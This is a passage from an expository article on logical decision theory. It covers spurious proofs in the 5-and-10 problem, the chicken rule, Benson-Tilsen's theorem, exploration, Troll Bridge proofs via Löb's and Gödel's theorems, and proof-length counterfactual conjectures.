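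The agent therefore needs no limit on proof length. It can stop at the first value it finds for each action because there is no second value to find, so the search order no longer matters. The way a spurious proof might work doesn't matter either, because any wrong value for an action would contradict the right value and so prove that the agent does not take that action.

One commenter wanted to drop step 1 and have the agent ignore any action that PA proves it will not take, then choose the best of the rest. Nesov described this as a kind of fatalism. If PA proved that the agent takes the $5, the agent would rule out the $10 and take the $5 without a reason to prefer it. It would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do.

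### What the result assumes

Slepnev's argument requires PA to be sound, and the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows why consistency is not enough. Suppose the agent has two actions, a and b, and first checks for a proof of "A ≠ a". If its proof system proved this, the agent would take a. The system could verify that from the agent's code and the proof, so it would also prove "A = a" and would be inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to rule out a proof that the agent doesn't take the first action it checks.

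Consistency is not enough for the second. Suppose the agent uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent if PA is. This system proves that it is itself inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so it proves that "A ≠ a" has a proof. It concludes that the agent takes a, and therefore proves "A ≠ b". In fact "A ≠ a" has no proof, because the system is consistent and proves "A = a". The oracle finds only the proof of "A ≠ b", so the agent takes b whatever its value, even if b is jumping off the cliff.

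Another commenter worried that Slepnev's own proof that the agent takes one box would trigger step 1 and make the agent take both. The proof does not trigger step 1, because it assumes that PA is sound and so is not a proof in PA. It can probably be carried out in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but the agent does not search for proofs in ZFC. If it did, Slepnev's proof would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

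The agent also needs a provable value for every action, or it gives up at step 2. Slepnev hoped that the problems it can handle would roughly match the "fair" ones, where utility depends only on what the agent does. A world that rewards agents for having a particular source code is unfair, and someone could design such a world to punish any decision theory. Games between different programs are harder to dismiss, and the values in them may not be provable. A reader suggested counting a missing value as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the resulting choice optimal.

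### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

The chicken rule might be just one of several good remedies. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for one class of agents, nothing else reliably works.

These agents, introduced in the previous section, go down a list of possible utilities for each action, store the first one that PA can prove, and take the action with the highest stored value. They have no separate chicken clause. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the utility depends only on which action the agent returns. The world is also transparent, meaning that PA can prove the true utility u of each action a, in the form "A = a implies U = u".

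Let f be the first value on an action's list. The agent always stores either f or the true utility u for that action. If PA proves a wrong value for the action, then the wrong and right values together imply that the agent will not take it. PA can then prove any value for the action, including f, and the agent stores f because it checks f first. So f is the value the agent gives an action if PA proves that the agent will not take it.

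Benson-Tilsen says that one action dominates another if its u and its f are both higher than the other's f. His theorem states that, ties aside, the agent takes the only action that dominates every action with higher true utility and is not dominated by any action with lower true utility.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the first value is 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. The $5 has u = 5 and f = 5, both higher than 0, so it dominates the $10. The theorem then implies that the agent takes the $5, which matches the earlier derivation from Löb's theorem.

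Adding a symbol ∞, which counts as higher than any number, to the top of both lists prevents either note from dominating the other, because no true utility is higher than ∞. Taking the $10 is the better action and no worse action dominates it, so the agent takes the $10.

The agent first asks the oracle whether PA proves "A = 5 implies U = ∞", and later asks the same about the $10. The true utilities are 5 and 10, so PA can prove such a statement only if it refutes the action. If PA refuted either action, the agent would store ∞ for that action and end up taking an action with ∞ stored. PA would then have proved that the agent does not take an action that it does take. Since PA is sound, the oracle answers no both times. The agent moves down its lists, stores 5 and 10, and takes the $10. Putting ∞ first has the same effect as the chicken clause, because the agent would choose a refuted action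 over one that was not refuted.

The corollary concerns a designer who knows which actions and utilities are possible, but not which action has which utility. Suppose some possible utility y is higher than the lowest f of any action. If another action is worth y, it dominates the action with the lowest f, and the agent never takes that action even if it is worth far more than y. To prevent this, the designer has to start every list with a value at least as high as every possible utility, which means ∞ or the highest possible utility if there is one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action.

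The guarantee has to hold for every assignment of utilities. A designer who knew what each note was worth could choose other lists that lead the agent to the $10. The corollary also does not cover agents that search differently, such as Slepnev's 2010 agent, which compared all the values it could prove. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that agents with unlimited logical ability may have to limit their self-knowledge.

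### What the agent gives up

An agent with the chicken clause cannot prove, before it acts, that it will not do something absurd. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether such an agent would delete the clause if it could rewrite its code. In the bridge problem, the clause allows another proof based on Löb's theorem, this time against crossing.

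The idea that a choosing agent should not predict its own choice is older than Nesov's rule. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, analyses two paradoxes about choice and proposes a principle of acyclicity to restrict such predictions, modelled on the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid paradoxes in logic. Gaifman's principle constrains how to describe a choice from the agent's point of view, while Nesov's rule puts the constraint into the agent's code by making the agent contradict any prediction that PA could prove.

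This rule is a form of diagonalisation, the technique used to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Given a supposed universal predictor, one writes a program that consults the predictor about the program's own behaviour and does the opposite of what is predicted. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, considers the same technique as a way for an agent to make its decisions unpredictable.

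The agent does not lose all self-knowledge. In Benson-Tilsen's model, suppose that 10 is the highest possible utility, that both lists start with 10, and that ties go to the $10. PA can then prove that the agent takes the $10, because the value the agent stores for the $5 cannot be higher than 10. PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the $5, which gives the agent a spurious value of 10 for the $5. This does no harm, because the agent still takes the $10 under the tie-break rule.

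*A Solution to Spurious Counterfactuals* offers a joking version of the rule for people. A visitor to a park works out what would follow from each of her options. If she concludes that she definitely would not do one of them, she has to do it immediately. The essay recommends choosing a set of acceptable options first, because otherwise the thought "I would never scream as loud as possible in public" would oblige her to scream. People often reach such conclusions by unsound reasoning. The rule is safe only for an agent whose proof system is never wrong about the agent.

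### Searches that have to stop

A real program has no oracle, so it can look for refutations of its actions only up to some length. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent sets that length itself. It first searches until it has proved a value for every action. Let L be the length of the longest proof it found. The agent then looks for refutations shorter than f(L), where f is a fast-growing function such as f(L) = 10^L. If it finds one, it takes the refuted action.

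Suppose the first search proves a wrong value for an action. Together with the proof of the right value, this gives a proof that the agent does not take the action, and that proof is only a little longer than the other two combined. If it is shorter than f(L), the agent finds it and, following the rule, takes the action. The agent's run is a finite computation, so PA also proves that the agent takes the action, which is impossible if PA is consistent. The argument therefore no longer needs PA to be sound, but it does need the proof of the right value to be short enough. If the world runs a very long computation before returning a value, that proof may be longer than f(L), and the argument no longer rules out a wrong value.

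*A Solution to Spurious Counterfactuals* arrived at the rule independently, and Nesov then told its author that the idea already existed. Its program considers one action at a time, going through proofs in order of length. If it first finds a proof of the action's value, it moves on to the next action, but if it first finds a refutation, it takes the action at once. If the shortest proof of a value has length n, PA has no refutation of that action within n steps. The proof therefore cannot work by refuting the action and then deriving any value from the contradiction, because it would have to contain the refutation. A spurious proof could still derive the value by a shorter route. A designer can make this harder by searching for refutations for another hundred steps, but this slows the program.

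*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious proofs can arise without triggering the rule. Just before choosing a note, its agent pictures that note's number and no other. Someone can prove from brain scans that the agent will picture 5, and that if it takes the $10, it will have pictured 10. Taking the $10 would then imply a contradiction, and therefore any utility at all, even though nobody has first proved anything about which note the agent takes. A perfect predictor could serve in place of the mental picture.

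But the two facts about the picture refute "A = 10" in one more step. An agent with an oracle would learn of that refutation and take the $10, so a sound system cannot contain both facts. The objection works better against a bounded search, where the agent may find the spurious value and stop before it reaches the refutation, though searching up to 10^L would normally leave ample room for one more step.

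The essay's wider complaint, that the rule is a hack, is harder to answer. The rule prevents one kind of contradiction but does not explain how an agent should reason about actions it does not take. Slepnev admitted in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that he could not say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. A reader proposed that "P implies Q" is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

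### When the probability of an action is zero

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditional expectation, which is the utility the agent expects after adding "I take this action" to what it knows. To calculate this for action a, the agent divides by the probability that it takes a:

E(U | A = a) = Σ u · P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

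If the agent is certain that it will not take a, the expectation is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. The proof-based agent, by contrast, could prove any value for the action.

Demski lists four versions of the remedy in *Troll Bridge*. The original rule takes an action if there is a proof that the agent will not take it. The second version takes any action whose probability is zero. These two are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly what its logic refutes. The third version takes any action whose probability is below some small threshold ε. The conditional expectation is then defined, but it may be badly wrong because the agent has little experience with actions it almost never takes. The fourth version is random exploration, common in machine learning, in which the agent ignores its calculations with probability ε and tries something at random.

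The last two are closely related. An agent with a threshold does something else whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do, so its randomness comes from its own beliefs, whereas an exploring agent gets it from outside. Demski also connects exploration with the original chicken rule, which keeps each action consistent with PA so that the agent can reason about taking it. Exploration makes the agent actually take each action now and then, so that it can learn from the results.

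In practice, an agent with the original rule never carries out its threat if PA is sound, but an exploring agent that includes the cliff among its options will eventually jump off it.

Even the zero-probability version may not work as intended. Benson-Tilsen considers a framework in which the agent assigns probabilities to whole logical theories of the world. In that framework, taking every action of probability zero may only make the probability of such actions infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

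### Random actions and copies of the agent

A simpler remedy for spurious proofs might be exploration, which means dropping the chicken clause and having the agent act at random with some tiny probability. For a single agent in the 5-and-10 problem, this removes the original spurious proof, as the previous section explained, and the agent's expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is $10.

When a reader made this suggestion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev replied that the copies of the agent would need correlated random variables, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's problem, where the world program calls the agent twice, shows why the correlation matters. Suppose that in each call, independent noise replaces the agent's normal answer with the other one 1% of the time, and that the agent knows its normal answer is to take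 both boxes.

The first call then returns "one box" with probability 0.01, whatever the second call returns. So the agent expects 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 from taking one box, and 11,000 from taking both. If it knew that its normal answer was one box, the figures would be 990,000 and 991,000. Taking both looks better by 1,000 in either case, just as it does to someone who treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. The agent therefore takes both, and the second box is empty 99 times out of 100.

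Shared noise would solve this problem, because both calls would always return the same answer and the agent would expect 1,000,000 from taking one box and 1,000 from taking both. But to do this, the designer has to know which parts of the world run the agent's program. Slepnev's agent is supposed to work this out for itself, even when someone has rewritten the world program so that the copies are hard to recognise.

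The reader then suggested using the noise only in the agent's reasoning. The agent would imagine that every program like itself had a small probability p of being replaced by one that acts at random, and ask what happens to its conditional expectations as p approaches zero. Slepnev accepted that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the copies were always replaced together, but he thought that was too much to assume. He doubted it would work if they were replaced independently. The calculation above supports this doubt, because the difference of 1,000 stays the same however small the noise is.

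Independent noise also doesn't help the twins in Garrabrant's example, who get nothing if they take different notes. Suppose each twin expects both of them to take the $5, apart from a 1% chance of error. The expected utility of taking the $5 is then 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and that of taking the $10 is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. So both twins take the $5, even without a spurious proof.

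## Troll Bridge and the proof that crossing ends badly

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent following the chicken rule won't take a given action, so no proof about an action can start from such a result. The agent can still prove something strange about an action it does not take.

In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, a troll lives under a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who had stated the problem earlier without a troll. Demski thinks the story came from Benson-Tilsen.

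Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so that □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. The world pays as follows:

- If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, U = −10.
- If the agent crosses and PA is consistent, U = 10.
- If the agent does not cross, U = 0.

Almost every mathematician believes PA is consistent. If they are right, the bridge is safe, and a program that simply returned "cross" would get 10.

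The agent in the problem looks for proofs instead. It starts with the highest value and tries crossing before staying, where "stay" is short for not crossing:

1. If PA proves "cross implies U = 10", cross.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "stay implies U = 10", stay.
3. Otherwise, if PA proves "cross implies U = 0", cross.
4. Otherwise, if PA proves "stay implies U = 0", stay.
5. Otherwise, stay.

This program has no separate chicken clause, but line 1 has the same effect for crossing. Benson-Tilsen's lists work the same way when they start with the highest possible utility.

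### The proof

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The aim is to show that PA proves "□B implies B". Reason inside PA:

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only on line 1 or line 3, so PA proves either "cross implies U = 10" or "cross implies U = 0".
4. PA also proves B, and U cannot have two values, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
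5. PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. So the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Steps 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, then U = −10, which is B.
8. So □B implies B.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

Demski passes quickly over step 5, which needs more argument than it seems to. Step 4 only makes PA unsound. To be inconsistent, PA must also prove that the agent crosses. A commenter supplied the missing argument. Since PA refutes crossing, it proves "cross implies U = 10", because anything follows from a refuted supposition. PA also proves that this proof exists, and it proves from line 1 that if such a proof exists, the agent crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses, which contradicts step 4.

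Another commenter argued by contradiction. If PA is consistent, line 1 ensures that PA cannot prove in advance that the agent will not cross. Step 4 gives such a proof, so PA is not consistent.

The proof works for "U = −10" because the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The same argument does not prove that crossing implies an arbitrary statement, such as 1 = 2. The first five steps still work with "1 = 2" in place of "U = −10", and they again lead to the result that PA is inconsistent. But step 6 has no counterpart, because an inconsistency in PA makes "1 = 2" provable but does not make it true.

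PA proves B. If PA also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, it would prove that the agent does not cross, and by the reasoning in step 5 it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, lines 1 and 3 find no proof, and the agent does not cross. PA proves "stay implies U = 0" directly from the code of the world, so the agent stops at line 4 at the latest and gets 0.

### Löb's theorem inside an assumption

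Demski's own write-up reverses the order of the two suppositions. Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then supposes □B, and derives "□B implies B". Demski then applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses.

Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that this is not valid in general. If PA proves "C implies (□B implies B)" for some statement C, it does not follow that PA proves "C implies B". If it did follow, C could be the statement "□B implies B". PA trivially proves that C implies C, so it would prove "(□B implies B) implies B" for every B. This is the faulty version of Löb's theorem from *The Cartoon Guide*, which leads to 2 = 1.

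The proof above avoids the problem because it discharges both suppositions before using Löb's theorem. Demski used this order in an earlier reply to Armstrong. Discharging the suppositions first doesn't weaken the proof, because B itself begins with "if the agent crosses".

Armstrong also noted that the original move is valid if "provable" means provable from PA with C added as an axiom. Demski's argument meets this condition. With "the agent crosses" as the extra axiom, PA proves B exactly when PA alone proves "if the agent crosses, then if the agent crosses, U = −10". The repeated condition is redundant, so this statement is equivalent to B, and both ways of writing the proof give the same theorem.

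### The version without a troll

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a simpler agent and different payoffs. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 always pays 5. The agent has two lines:

1. If PA proves "A = 1 implies U = 10", return 1.
2. Otherwise, return 2.

PA proves that action 1 would pay 0. This follows from Gödel's second theorem, because the agent would have to prove its own logic consistent before it took action 1. Inside PA, the argument runs:

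1. Suppose A = 1. Then the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "A = 1 implies U = 10".
2. PA can check that proof, and it knows the agent's code, so PA proves A = 1.
3. So PA proves U = 10.
4. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, so U = 0.

PA can prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem about itself, so it can carry out step 5 and therefore proves "A = 1 implies U = 0". If PA is consistent, the agent's search fails and the agent takes the 5.

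Eisenstat uses Gödel's theorem slightly differently. He adds to PA the assumption that A = 1 and U is not 0. The enlarged system proves that PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have paid 0. It also proves, as in steps 1 to 3, that A = 1 and U = 10 are theorems of PA, and so that the added assumption is one too. Adding a theorem to a consistent system leaves it consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. As the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, Gödel's theorem holds for every sufficiently strong mathematical theory, including this one. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the added assumption.

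The same reasoning applies to the bridge. If the agent crosses on line 1, PA proves that it crosses and gets 10. PA therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent. If the agent crosses on line 3, PA proves that crossing yields 0. But the code of the world never returns 0 for crossing, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, even though it does, and is again inconsistent. The bridge blows up in both cases, which proves B without assuming □B.

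Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's, so unsurprisingly both lead to B, but the two arguments use different facts about the agent. The argument from Gödel's theorem assumes that the agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing is safe. The argument from Löb's theorem uses the agent's response to a proof of B. If the agent had such a proof and crossed anyway, something would have to be wrong with its logic. An agent that crosses whenever the odds are good enough does not need a proof of safety, so the first argument does not apply to it, but the second may.

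### Short proofs as a guide to counterfactuals

Eisenstat built his example to refute a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. The conjecture came out of a decision theory workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it was jokingly known as the "trolljecture". Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "P implies Q" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "P implies not Q", then Q is what would really happen if P were true.

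The 5-and-10 problem shows the appeal of basing counterfactuals on proof length. A proof that taking the $10 yields 10 can be very short, because the payoff follows directly from the world's code. A proof that it yields 0 must first show that the agent will not take the $10, which usually takes longer. The chicken rule for bounded searches relies on a similar difference in length, and Demski describes this approach as essentially a generalisation of chicken rules.

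The conjecture was deliberately informal. It does not define "much shorter" or what would really happen, so a counterexample has to rely on intuition about what would have happened.

In Eisenstat's example, let P be "A = 1" and Q be "U = 0". PA proves "P implies Q" but does not prove "P implies not Q". Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent if PA is, and this system proves that the agent's search succeeds, that the agent takes action 1, and that it gets 0. PA alone therefore cannot rule out that combination. Since only the first implication has a proof, the example satisfies the conjecture's condition in the strongest possible way.

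The conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. That seems wrong. The consistency of PA is a fact of arithmetic and does not depend on what one program returns, so the agent would have received 10.

Eisenstat anticipates the reply that such worlds are too strange for intuition to be reliable. He argues that someone unsure about them might give both payoffs some probability, and that it would be surprising if the right notion of a counterfactual assigned all the probability to the less plausible one. He also points to the step in the proof that goes from "the agent took action 1" to "its search succeeded". This is good reasoning for an observer who sees the agent take action 1 and wonders why. But the search causes the action, so the step reasons from effect to cause, whereas a counterfactual about an action should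 concern what follows from it. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, one avoids this by cutting the links between the action and its causes before working out its effects. Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of this operation yet.

Comparing a proof with a missing proof is arguably not a comparison of lengths, so Eisenstat also gives a version in which the agent only checks proofs of up to n characters. PA can then prove "A = 1 implies U is not 0", because running the agent to the end shows that it takes action 2. But every such proof is long. If a proof within the agent's limit showed that action 1 yields 10, the agent would find it and take action 1. The misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 is only about log n characters long, so as n increases it becomes far shorter than any proof that U is not 0.

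*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions a second counterexample, by Benja Fallenstein, in which the payoff depends directly on whether PA can predict the agent. Action 1 yields 10, or 0 if PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. Action 2 yields 5 as before. To take action 1, Eisenstat's two-line agent needs a proof that PA does not prove "A ≠ 1". But an inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that PA fails to prove even one statement is also a proof that PA is consistent. PA can have such a proof only if it is inconsistent, and then it also proves "A ≠ 1". So PA again proves that action 1 would yield 0.

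### The conjecture after revision

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the idea by changing the premises. To find out what would happen if Eisenstat's agent took action 1, one assumes that it does and that PA is consistent. These premises contradict each other, since PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, so both "U = 10" and "U = 0" can be proved from these premises.

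But the proofs differ in length. "U = 10" follows in a few steps from the code of the world. A proof of "U = 0" apparently has to derive the contradiction first, which requires proving Gödel's second theorem. The revised conjecture scores each statement between 0 and 1, with a high score if the statement has a much shorter proof than its negation. "U = 10" then scores close to 1 and "U = 0" close to 0, which matches intuition.

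When the premises are contradictory, every statement has a proof of some length, so no score reaches 0 or 1. The post suggests this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because deriving a contradiction from that assumption takes so long. The scores were meant for an outside observer who asks what would have happened, and the post makes no claim about what an agent would do if it used them to choose.

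According to an update at the top of the post, the revised version also fails because of another counterexample by Eisenstat.

*Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as more proofs are found. Roughly, a statement gets a low value in an impossible world if adding it to the description of that world makes a contradiction much quicker to derive. This gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but the values no longer behave like probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every set of one, two or three of them has a value of about ½. Any probability distribution gives the four statements of the form "one of these three will happen" a total of 3, but their values add up to about 2, and a trader can exploit the difference. The post therefore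 uses a looser measure, in which the value of "one of these events will happen" can be less than the sum of the events' values. Its author was fairly sure that suitable values always exist, but could not show that all the required properties fit together.

Precise values do not resolve Eisenstat's complaint about direction, because a measure based on length cannot distinguish a short derivation that goes from an action back to its cause from one that goes forward.

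### Refusing to cross and expecting an explosion

The agent does not cross the bridge. Separately, PA proves that the bridge would have blown up if the agent had crossed.

The first result is easy to explain without the second. This agent would cross only if it found a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0. If PA is consistent, neither proof exists. The program never looks for a proof that crossing yields −10, and Eisenstat's agent never looks for a proof that action 1 yields 0. Both agents decline the risky action because they find no proof in its favour. Demski finds this understandable, since the safety of the bridge depends on the consistency of the agent's own logic, which a proof-based agent cannot know.

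Demski objects to the second result. An agent that cannot tell whether PA is consistent should presumably be unsure what would happen on the bridge. Instead, it proves that crossing leads to the worst outcome, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Whether that reasoning is mistaken is disputed.

B is true, but only vacuously, since the agent does not cross. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proved a similar statement about the $10 by first proving that the agent would not take it. PA cannot do the same at the bridge, because by step 5 it would be inconsistent if it proved that the agent does not cross. The chicken rule therefore works as intended and is never triggered. PA instead proves B from what crossing would imply about the agent's logic, and that proof depends on line 1, which serves as the chicken rule in this program.

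### How much depends on the agent's code

Armstrong also objected that the argument depends too much on how the agent is written. He suggested changing the last line to "otherwise, cross", or inserting lines just before it that look for proofs of −10. The agent could then cross without having proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, and step 3 would fail.

Neither change makes a difference for the five-line agent. PA proves "stay implies U = 0", so the agent always stops by line 4, and PA can prove that it does. The agent never reaches the last line or anything inserted just above it.

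Eisenstat's two-line agent reaches its default action. If that default were action 1, the agent would take action 1 whatever PA proved and receive 10. The proof would then fail, because taking action 1 would no longer imply that the search had succeeded.

Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default action, because a designer would need some way to choose the default in advance, which he thought impossible. He also pointed out that one can change the troll to suit the agent. If the agent crosses by default, the troll can blow up the bridge when PA is inconsistent or when the agent reaches its default. Demski conceded that the agent would then no longer be reasoning as if it controlled the consistency of PA. But he said it would still reject crossing by a circular argument, because it would take crossing as a sign of its own bad reasoning.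 He said he had not checked the proof for this troll in detail.

This second reply makes the problem unfair in the sense discussed under Slepnev's 2011 model. The original troll responds only to the agent's action and to a fact of arithmetic, but the altered troll also responds to which line of the program produced the action. The charge of circular reasoning also does not apply to a version of Eisenstat's agent that crosses by default. The altered troll does blow up that agent, so a proof that crossing ends badly is correct.

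Armstrong then described a more general agent, which goes through all possible values from highest to lowest and checks every action at each value. He thought that the proof would fail for this agent, and that neither its default nor the order of the actions would matter. Demski answered that the proof still works whatever the order, and Armstrong agreed.

But the order of the actions does matter. Swapping lines 1 and 2 of the five-line agent makes it first check whether PA proves "stay implies U = 10". If this agent crosses, PA did not prove that statement. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so PA must be consistent and the bridge is safe. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "cross implies U = 10". The agent therefore crosses unless PA also proves "stay implies U = 10". Combined with "stay implies U = 0", that would let PA prove that the agent crosses, and therefore that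 PA is consistent, which a consistent PA cannot prove. So if PA is consistent, the agent crosses and gets 10.

The original agent refuses to cross because it would cross if its logic were inconsistent. The swapped agent would stay in that case, so its crossing is a sign that its logic is consistent.

Demski's idea of matching the troll to the agent still works against the swapped agent, and it does not have to make the problem unfair. Let the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves that PA is inconsistent. A sound PA proves no such thing, so the bridge is again safe in fact. Now reason inside PA, and suppose that the swapped agent crosses:

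1. PA proves "cross implies U = 10". In other words, it proves that if the agent crosses, PA does not prove its own inconsistency.
2. PA can check that proof, so it proves that the agent crosses unless the first line makes it stay. The first line does so only if PA proves "stay implies U = 10", which amounts to proving that the agent crosses. So PA proves that either the agent crosses or PA proves that it crosses.
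3. In the first case, PA does not prove its own inconsistency. In the second case, PA proves that it does not prove its own inconsistency. That would be a proof of its own consistency, so PA would be inconsistent.
4. Combining the two cases, PA proves "if PA proves that it is inconsistent, then it is inconsistent".
5. By Löb's theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA proves that it is inconsistent. So the troll blows up the bridge.

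PA therefore proves that crossing pays −10, and if PA is sound, the swapped agent stays where it is.

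## The same refusal in agents that weigh probabilities

The five-line agent crosses only if it has a proof in favour of crossing, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. People cross bridges without proofs of safety, because the odds are good enough. So perhaps only agents that insist on proof refuse to cross.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski defines an agent that weighs probabilities, and argues that it refuses to cross even when crossing seems clearly better. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent, and the explosion has a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10. Crossing then seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001, which is about 9.9, while staying is worth 0.

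### The proof with probabilities

Let P be the agent's probability distribution. It respects logic, in the sense that it gives probability 0 to whatever PA refutes, and so, as long as PA is consistent, probability 1 to whatever PA proves. The agent has three rules:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if the two are equal.

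The first two rules adapt the chicken rule to probabilities. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of rule 1. If P assigns probability 0 only to statements PA refutes, rule 1 applies exactly when PA is inconsistent, so the troll's condition is much the same as before.

Let B again be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". Inside PA, the argument runs:

1. Suppose □B, and suppose that the agent crosses.
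2. If PA is inconsistent, it refutes crossing along with everything else. Then P(cross) = 0, and the agent crossed by rule 1.
3. If PA is consistent, P gives B probability 1. Unless P(cross) = 0, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so rule 3 would have kept it off the bridge. Again it must have crossed by rule 1.
4. Either way the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So □B implies B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

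The agent is certain of what PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and stays. If PA is sound, rule 1 never applies, and the agent could have crossed safely.

Rule 3 uses the probability that rule 1 applies given that the agent crosses, but the estimate of 9.9 used the unconditional probability that rule 1 applies. By B, the agent crosses only when rule 1 makes it cross. So if the agent gives rule 1 a 1% chance of applying, it also gives itself a 1% chance of crossing, and each crossing ends in an explosion. The probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses is therefore 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. If the agent thought the chance of inconsistency was one in a billion, both probabilities would be one in a billion and the ratio would still be 1.

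The size of the penalty doesn't matter either. Step 3 requires only that an explosion be worse than staying, so a penalty of 0.000001 gives the same result as a penalty of 10. In *Pitfalls with Proofs*, Casper sets both the penalty and the prior probability of an explosion to 0.000001, and his robot still refuses to cross. Demski could excuse the proof-based agent for staying because it can't take calculated risks, but he doesn't excuse an agent that weighs probabilities.

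He also considers an agent that crosses when the two expectations are equal, and has the troll punish crossings that result from a tie. This extra rule seems unnecessary, because under the supposition □B the expectations aren't tied, since −10 is less than 0, and so the original proof works whichever way the agent breaks ties.

### An agent that may never see the proof

P gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA, however long its proof. No real agent could do that, and a commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that the post's proof fails without this assumption.

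The objection depends on what □ means. If it means "provable in PA", then step 3 is wrong for a limited agent. B might have a proof that the agent has not found, and the agent might then cross because it still rates crossing highly. If □ means "the agent's own search finds a proof", step 3 is fine. But a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, and Löb's theorem is about systems at least as strong as PA. This implies that a limited agent might be immune to a trick that works on an agent that knows all of logic, which puzzled the commenter.

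Demski agreed that □ has to have the second meaning, but said that a limited theorem prover that uses PA can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself. He referred the commenter to Critch for the details. He conceded that this takes further assumptions, because a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof.

Critch's theorem suggests what those assumptions might be. Let the agent check every proof of up to k characters, and let B(k) be the statement that if this agent crosses, U = −10. Suppose the agent always ranks crossing below staying once it has found a proof of B(k). Then PA proves, for every k, that □ₖB(k) implies B(k), by the same steps as before. By Critch's theorem, for every k above some threshold, B(k) has a proof short enough for the agent to find. An agent with k below the threshold may well cross and get 10, in which case raising k above the threshold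 would make it worse off.

That covers exhaustive searches. An agent that searches more selectively, or decides to stop thinking before it reaches the proof, needs a separate analysis.

The same commenter had earlier made a simpler objection, that an uncertain agent can cross because it thinks crossing is 99% likely to be safe, with no proof either way. Demski replied that such an agent still takes proofs into account, so once it finds the proof of B, the probability it assigns to crossing safely drops from 99% to 0.

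### Learning from the crossings

The commenter also remarked that an agent that survived the bridge would have good outside evidence of its own consistency. This suggests letting the agent learn by facing the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crossing at random. It should then discover that the bridge holds.

But a random crossing is also a crossing "for a dumb reason", so Demski has the troll punish it. In a small fraction of rounds, his exploring agent tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds it follows rules 1 to 3, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

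The proof needs only one more case. Suppose PA proves that crossing in a given round leads to −10, and the agent crosses in that round anyway. The agent knew the outcome of each action, so it can't have crossed because crossing looked better. Either it was exploring or P(cross) was 0, and the bridge blows up in both cases. Löb's theorem then yields a proof that crossing leads to −10.

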